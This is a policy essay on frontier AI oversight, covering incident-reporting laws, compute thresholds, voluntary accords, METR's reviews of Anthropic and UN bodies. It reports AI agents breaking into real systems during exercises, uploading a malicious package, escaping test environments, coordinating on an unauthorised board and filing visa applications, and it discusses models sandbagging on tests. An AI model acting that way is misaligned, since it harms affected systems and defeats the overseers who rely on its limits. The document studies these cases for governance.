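More serious events could also fall outside the state laws. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that four Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that it believed were cut off from the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Nothing suggests that these cyberattacks caused the deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses that would make them reportable in California or New York.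 Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to evade its oversight. The EU Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches fits these incidents much better.

Even under a five-day rule, how soon an incident is reported depends on the company's own monitoring, because the five days start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like these and missed one from January 2026, which it found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million. New York's reporting period starts a little earlier than California's, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But a company that does not check its logs may never learn that much, and none of the three laws sets a deadline for checking them.

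### Why compute thresholds are losing their grip

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024 that regulators use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, update the threshold over time and combine it with other measures. The EU followed this advice more closely than California and New York, where a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

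That matters because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of them at the frontier, stayed below the threshold. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

In both states, a company becomes a frontier developer with one training run above the compute threshold, but the framework, the model reports and the duty to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. If a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells five others below the threshold, it must publish a report on the first but not on the other five, even if one of them is better at writing malicious software. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, but for models below the threshold the public still depends on voluntary disclosure, as it does under the G7 framework.

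Outsiders also can't check which side of the line a model falls on. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who follows the subject closely, had guessed that the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN's post about the disclosure, he says he now thinks the model is about a third smaller than he had assumed and needed about half as much computing hardware.

The laws also differ in what they count as training. The AI Act includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, while the state laws mention only the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company used a very large model to generate training data for a small one, California would arguably count only the computation used to train the small one.

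Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25, as 机器之心 reports. This would cover many models that are now below the threshold, and the revenue test would still protect small firms. But algorithms would keep improving and reducing the compute that models need, so the new threshold would become less effective over time, like the old one. A low threshold can also cover too many models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. There may be fewer if developers need less compute than expected, but the models left out will not necessarily be harmless.

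### Capability, revenue and research spending

The obvious replacement is capability, since that is what worries people. Pretraining loss would be a poor measure of capability because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan prefers a combined index measured after training. To score low on it, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

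Test scores also have problems as legal thresholds. A developer can calculate training compute beforehand but learns its model's score only after training. That score depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. A law would have to specify the tests and the computing power allowed for them, and keep revising both as models begin to pass the tests easily.

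Revenue is easy to verify, and better algorithms do not reduce it. California and New York apply the revenue test in addition to the compute test, so it can only reduce the number of companies the laws cover. Used alone, a revenue test would cover large firms that train nothing dangerous and miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing.

Spending on AI research is harder to define than a number of operations, but it is a better basis for regulation. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier companies as a whole, with annual research spending as one possible trigger. Kaplan's findings strengthen their case. He thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even when no single run is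 very large. A spending test would still cover a cheap model if the company that made it spent heavily on research. Companies would have an incentive to record research spending under other headings, but tax authorities already deal with similar problems when firms claim research credits. I expect a spending test, combined with a power like the Commission's to designate individual models, to hold up better than any fixed number of operations.

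California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. In New York, one bill published by the State Senate would have the regulator review its detailed rules every year, and another, printed in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would add third-party verification.

### Federal override and copies abroad

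The federal government may override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or the courts can set one aside. New York finished its amendment three months later, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October 2026, still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date. In early December 机器之心 still described the 10^26 threshold as current law in both states.

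SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California and New York would both accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if the federal rules were at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

Whether these laws become a world standard depends partly on how companies respond. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way firms often apply EU rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule. Safety frameworks suit this pattern because a company can publish the same one in every country. Governments have also borrowed from each other. New York copied California, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 operations as a threshold for its safety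 duties.

The confidential reports do not spread in the same way. The AI Office may receive a detailed assessment that nobody in Japan or Brazil sees, and SB 53 lists only American recipients for the incident reports that California passes on. Companies can also resist, as Meta did with the Code, or release a product later in Europe. The rest of the world will probably see public documents in a common style, while the more sensitive facts stay in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany.

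### China's filing system

Unlike these laws, China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly concern what chatbots tell the public. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can hold the service back, whereas a developer in California only has to publish its report by the day of release.

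The company applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits documents on its training data, its security assessment and its tests. The technical standard for the filing lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. An app that only uses someone else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure, called registration.

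These rules have no compute or revenue threshold, so small firms must also file, and the regulator gets a fuller list of public services than the EU or California does. The regulator publishes the names of the services but not their test results. The Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they leave out the internal use that SB 53 tries to cover.

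However, China's general cybersecurity rules may be stricter on the theft of model weights than any of the three Western laws. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had to report relatively serious incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. A Chinese developer would have to meet this deadline if the authorities treated stolen weights as such an incident, but the rules would not require anyone to tell a foreign government.

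## Outside audits under the White House accord and the Paris Declaration

New York's legislators dropped mandatory audits from the RAISE Act, and California only asks large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Two voluntary agreements signed in autumn 2026 call for independent evaluation of frontier models, but neither defines who counts as independent. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since that day). Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November.

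### The White House accord

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the one-page White House accord to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated a draft after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

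According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". This is a narrow question, because if a company intends its staff to read only one in every thousand logs of its AI agents, and they do, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* as calling it "morally binding" and predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could raise problems under competition law.

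On 3 December, the companies and the White House task force on AI agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. The roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity (The News International, *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

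Oddly, the deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check, and the company writes those standards itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have some practice from a pilot assessment early in the year, which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

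### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration is broader but sets no deadlines. In the text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

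Standard formats would make companies easier to compare than they are in the G7 reports. But a test loses much of its value once developers can train their models on it, and a test of whether a model helps to build weapons may be dangerous to publish. The text also does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

Developers commit to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets outsiders test its models could claim to have nothing more to do. Developers make a firmer promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, but this has no effect where an authority has not set any standards. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training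 and internal use.

The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share warnings about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". These warnings could cover near misses, which the laws in the EU, California and New York mostly leave out. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security exercises would probably qualify. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of such reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so companies still have no common channel for reporting incidents.

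| | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord only | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | United States |
| Paris Declaration only | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, Synthesia | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Both | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
| Neither | Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others | China, Germany, India and most others |

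Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it.

| Open question | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who is independent enough to audit? | Undefined | "Qualified" and "independent", both undefined |
| What may the auditor see? | Undefined | Undefined |
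| What is the standard? | The company's own controls | A common framework, still to come |
| Who publishes the findings? | No duty to publish | Non-sensitive findings, but nobody assigned to decide what is sensitive |
| What happens to a company that breaks its promise? | No penalty | No penalty |

### What an audit involves

An audit of a frontier developer starts with a contract that sets out what question the auditor will answer, what material the auditor will see, who pays and who controls publication. These terms can largely determine the result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai also warns against auditors who helped to design the controls they examine. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern about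 conflicts of interest has a well-known precedent in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for auditing, and it approved accounts that proved unreliable the following year.

The company then sets out its claims and evidence in writing. Unlike accountants, AI auditors have no rulebook to check these against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test does not prove much, because training may have just taught the model to do well on such tests.

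How much the auditor can find out next depends on access. With documents alone, an auditor can check whether the company's reasoning is coherent. With access to models and logs, the auditor can search a random sample of transcripts for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed, or stage misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures. Checking the same records again is often worthwhile, as Anthropic learned when its first search for break-ins missed one.

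At the end, the auditor reports the findings and its confidence in them. The company comments on the draft and may ask for redactions. Under the White House accord, the report goes to the board committee. One audit a year is probably too few, since a developer may release several models in that time. Desai points to a new service, from the American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, that includes fresh tests of AI agents every quarter.

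### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a long argument, with eight main claims, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely that any model has severe, undetected misalignment in all its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first two judgements. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent.

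METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access needed to check the evidence behind it, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments on the draft did not change any of METR's conclusions.

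The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. Such reassurance soon goes out of date, and Anthropic had already built at least two newer models by the time the review appeared.

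Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omission, since describing what the monitors miss could help an attacker. But the omitted examples pointed towards more risk, so people who read only the public version would have been too optimistic. These readers now know from METR that the public evidence is incomplete, but they cannot judge how much difference the omitted examples make.

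METR now has much better access, but its reviewers took on this job too early to benefit from it. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff get company hardware, a place to work and access to almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

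METR had also been reviewing, with more extensive access, a second part of the risk report, on models that automate research. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a sensible compromise because readers at least learn when to be cautious.

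Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

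METR's published work answers part of this criticism. METR openly disagreed with Anthropic's previous risk report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR is evidently willing to publish unwelcome findings, but it can't make Anthropic act on them, and six people can't examine everything that happens at a company that size.

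### What employees can tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees, who often know things the documents leave out. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator who had spoken to those employees might have warned of the problem earlier.

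Employees may hesitate to speak to an evaluator because their company could treat what they say as a leak. For example, a safety researcher might tell an evaluator about a weakness that the company left out of its risk report, and the company might then dismiss the researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researcher might reply that talking to evaluators was part of the job.

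Both could be right, since an employee can give an evaluator information in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders would probably see too little evidence to judge whether the company had applied a reasonable rule fairly. But whichever side was right, other employees might become more careful about what they tell evaluators, and auditors would then hear less.

The White House accord does not address what staff may tell an auditor. The companies could close this gap in their audit contracts by letting the auditor question staff in private and promising not to punish anyone for answering. In the Paris Declaration, governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. These provisions do not clearly cover a conversation with an auditor such as METR. California's whistleblower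 law does not clearly cover one either, because it protects warnings to public authorities and managers.

### Self-policing or state inspection

Trump defended self-policing on practical grounds. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball. Outside inspection is hard because few people have the necessary skills and many of them work for the companies. But METR has shown that outsiders can form a reasoned view of a company's risks within a few months if the company gives them access. A government could require companies to give that access, but it would still have to find enough qualified inspectors.

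Self-policing can start quickly. The six companies are due to have auditors three months after signing the accord, whereas the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years after the EU adopted the AI Act. Companies also sometimes act against their own commercial interest. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But they also note that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, so it may change less than it seems to.

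The main argument for state inspection is that a company suffers only part of the harm from an accident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that a race between developers leads to unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, and called for regulation and strong legal liability. Many Americans seem to share the concern. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

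Embedded evaluators have less authority than the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the two. Bank supervisors work for the state, can demand documents and can restrict what a bank does, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

The US government has started to ask for more than the accord contains. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the White House task force first acted after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord does not give the task force any penalties to impose.

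Financial auditing combines private auditors with state control. American listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, but since 2002 a public board has registered the audit firms, inspected their work and punished bad audits. A similar body for AI could license evaluators and guarantee them access, while leaving the technical work to specialists. This would largely meet Desai's objection about qualifications and Gyges's about authority. It also looks more promising than self-policing or an inspectorate that has to train all its own experts. It would not meet Cotra's objection, because even a licensed auditor with full access needs a reliable method.

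### The network of AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes can help develop those methods. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method, and even in how an institute hosted the model, could change the results. A regulation based on a test score can't be applied consistently if competent testers get different scores from the same model.

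The network has no power to enter a company or order a test, and its members have mostly relied on developers' consent. It can still offer a second opinion from public bodies that do not compete with the developers or sell them audits. The Paris signatories want it to make evaluation methods and results more comparable and easier for countries in different regions to use. That would help a government such as Sierra Leone's, which is unlikely to test frontier models by itself. The United States helped to found the network but did not sign the Paris Declaration, so the network gives American officials another way to agree on testing methods with the signatories.

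## The UN scientific panel and plans for an international AI agency

Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and the network of safety institutes began with only ten members. The United Nations is trying to give every country at least the same account of the evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual conference where governments discuss the panel's findings. Neither can inspect companies or make binding rules. Several governments and companies want a permanent organisation that would do more, and its supporters often compare it to the bodies that deal with climate change and nuclear technology.

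### How the panel and the Dialogue work

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the UN's scientific body and policy forum on AI to a group of advisers whom Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The advisers recommended both bodies, and member states agreed to them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres chose them from candidates in about 140 countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to Desmarais (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. No country may have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and the other 34 members come from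 34 other countries, including Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel assesses evidence but isn't allowed to tell governments what to do with it. For example, it can report that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it can't recommend a law requiring outside tests. In practice it comes fairly close to making recommendations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) suggests that regional safety institutes "may help" countries build the capacity to govern AI.

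The founding resolution restricts both bodies to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This line is awkward to draw because the same model can find flaws in a bank's software and in an enemy's power grid. The UN discusses military AI in separate forums.

The panel also has no right to see company records. It relies mainly on published research, company documents and consultations with scientists, so it knows little about unreleased models unless a developer or an evaluator has written about them.

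The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year alongside an existing conference. Governments, companies, scientists and campaign groups exchange views there but do not negotiate a text. All 193 member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore see monitoring as a lower priority than access to the technology.

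The Dialogue may not last long enough to become useful. The Assembly gave it no new money from the regular budget and has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want it to produce a global roadmap, including a common framework for testing frontier models and rules on what developers must disclose. Governments would have to negotiate such a document, but they excluded negotiation from the Dialogue when they set it up.

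### What the panel has found

The panel published its preliminary report five months after the Assembly approved its members. CADE notes that a full annual report is still to come. The report's most important finding for monitoring is that AI capabilities are improving faster than the ability to measure them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of older tests, which can no longer distinguish between strong models.

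A high test score may be misleading because the model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can also recognise a test, and might deliberately do badly when it measures dangerous abilities. Government experts can't easily tell which scores are misleading, because most of the test data they receive is data that developers choose to share.

The panel also documents how few countries have any influence over frontier AI. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models that year. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The report says models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A country whose people speak such a language can't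 rely on tests that an American or British institute ran in English.

The panel lists governance measures by companies, countries and international bodies, but finds only limited evidence on whether they work. It plans a separate brief on this question, which could be more useful to lawmakers than another survey of risks.

These briefs can appear between annual reports. In September the panel issued one on AI agents, describing how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the brief came out just as the General Assembly opened, about two months after the break-in. Two months is quick for a UN body but much too slow for the brief to serve as a warning.

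### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the assessment worked in its first year.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
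|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | UN General Assembly | British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU |
| Subject | Benefits and risks of AI, civilian uses only | Risks of advanced general-purpose AI |
| Evidence | Mostly published research and company documents | Published sources only |
| Who decides on the text | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair |
| Role of governments | Approve the members, but not the text | Advisers from 30 countries comment on drafts and can dissent |

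The advisers on the Safety Report use their right to dissent. Ireland's representative, for example, complained that the tone of the interim version was "excessively negative". Bengio could still publish what he thought the evidence supported, because Britain had given him, as chair, full editorial control. This arrangement made the work faster, but mostly rich countries took part, and a government that disliked the result could easily disown it.

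Neither group can demand confidential data. METR's six staff inside Anthropic can probably learn more about that company's unreleased models than either group can. A government that wants to know what a particular model can do needs its own testers or a law like the EU's.

Pouget and colleagues recommended keeping two separate assessments. Independent scientists would continue to write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The UN would run a slower process in which governments helped write the text, which would make it harder for them to ignore. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN panel could weaken the content on risk without winning over governments.

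The General Assembly then created a panel close to the kind they had warned against. The first half of the warning has largely not come true. The preliminary report covers farming and education, but it also states plainly that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The second half looks more accurate, since the US government voted against the panel and has no stake in its reports.

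The two assessments also overlap. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that Bengio highlighted the rapid rise of autonomous agents at a February session on the Safety Report's 2026 edition. The panel's report also covers agents at length, and it cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two therefore does not count as independent confirmation.

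### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

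Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all asked for a way to report AI incidents across borders, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate reports, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. Amodei's version covered only incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of an incident in July, suggested making firms share the full record of what an agent did.

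Altman and Amodei both called for common standards for testing models. Amodei also proposed that countries start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems to verify each other's commitments. Bengio wanted agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. The two chief executives also have a commercial reason to prefer international rules, because a company that slows down or discloses more on its own can lose ground to its rivals. This helps to explain why competitors agreed on so much.

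The US government rejected the idea. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios telling the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". A day earlier, in a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" at a previous Council meeting, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records.

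China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and warned against forming blocs that force others to take sides. Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, the form in which Chinese developers release much of their work. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China gives up little by taking this position for now. The position appeals to developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and leaves open whether China would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

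The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. As long as the United States maintains its position, the Council can do little about AI beyond hearing warnings.

### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 42 abstentions.

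The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes reports mostly procedural objections. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure, and Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the content, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches.

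Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Some countries outside the Western group had doubts too. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

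America's European allies had supported the panel in February, so the vote was not a rejection of it. Suspicion of Russia's motives probably influenced the vote. Still, the draft proposed far less than an international agency, and only 79 of the UN's 193 members voted for it. It now goes to the full Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding.

### Plans for a standing body

OpenAI has backed a new organisation outside the UN. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that the company supported a US-led body with China as a member. Governments would use it to develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The body would include the two countries that matter most, but it would need leadership from a US government that opposes new global structures,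 and China would have to accept US leadership.

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and President Xi Jinping took up at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and their description includes no way for members to check what a Chinese or American developer is doing. The focus on cooperation matches what governments asked for before the Geneva Dialogue, and it may attract countries that want computing power and training more than they want inspections.

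Britain wants to work through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that it would seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the right members for this, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. It will probably produce a set of principles that somebody else would have to turn into a system of checks.

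Guterres has asked for a framework with independent oversight to manage AI risks. Such a framework could give the UN a standing role, but it would face the same American opposition as the UN's other AI proposals.

### Comparing AI with climate and nuclear technology

Supporters of an international AI body often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, or to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each depends on conditions that AI only partly meets.

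| | IPCC | IAEA | A body for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Published research; it inspects nothing | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Models, training runs and data centres |
| Who owns it | Most of the data is public | States, or companies under state licence | A few private companies |
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, by measuring gases and temperatures | Yes, by weight | Chips partly, capabilities hardly |
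| What states gain | A say in the agreed text | Civil nuclear technology and assurance about their neighbours | Not settled |

The UN panel resembles the IPCC only loosely. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for those governments to reject the science later. Pouget and colleagues say the IPCC process usually takes five to seven years. A report on frontier AI would be useless by then. The UN panel does without government approval and finished its first report in five months. That was probably the right choice, but the panel can't expect its findings to carry the same political weight.

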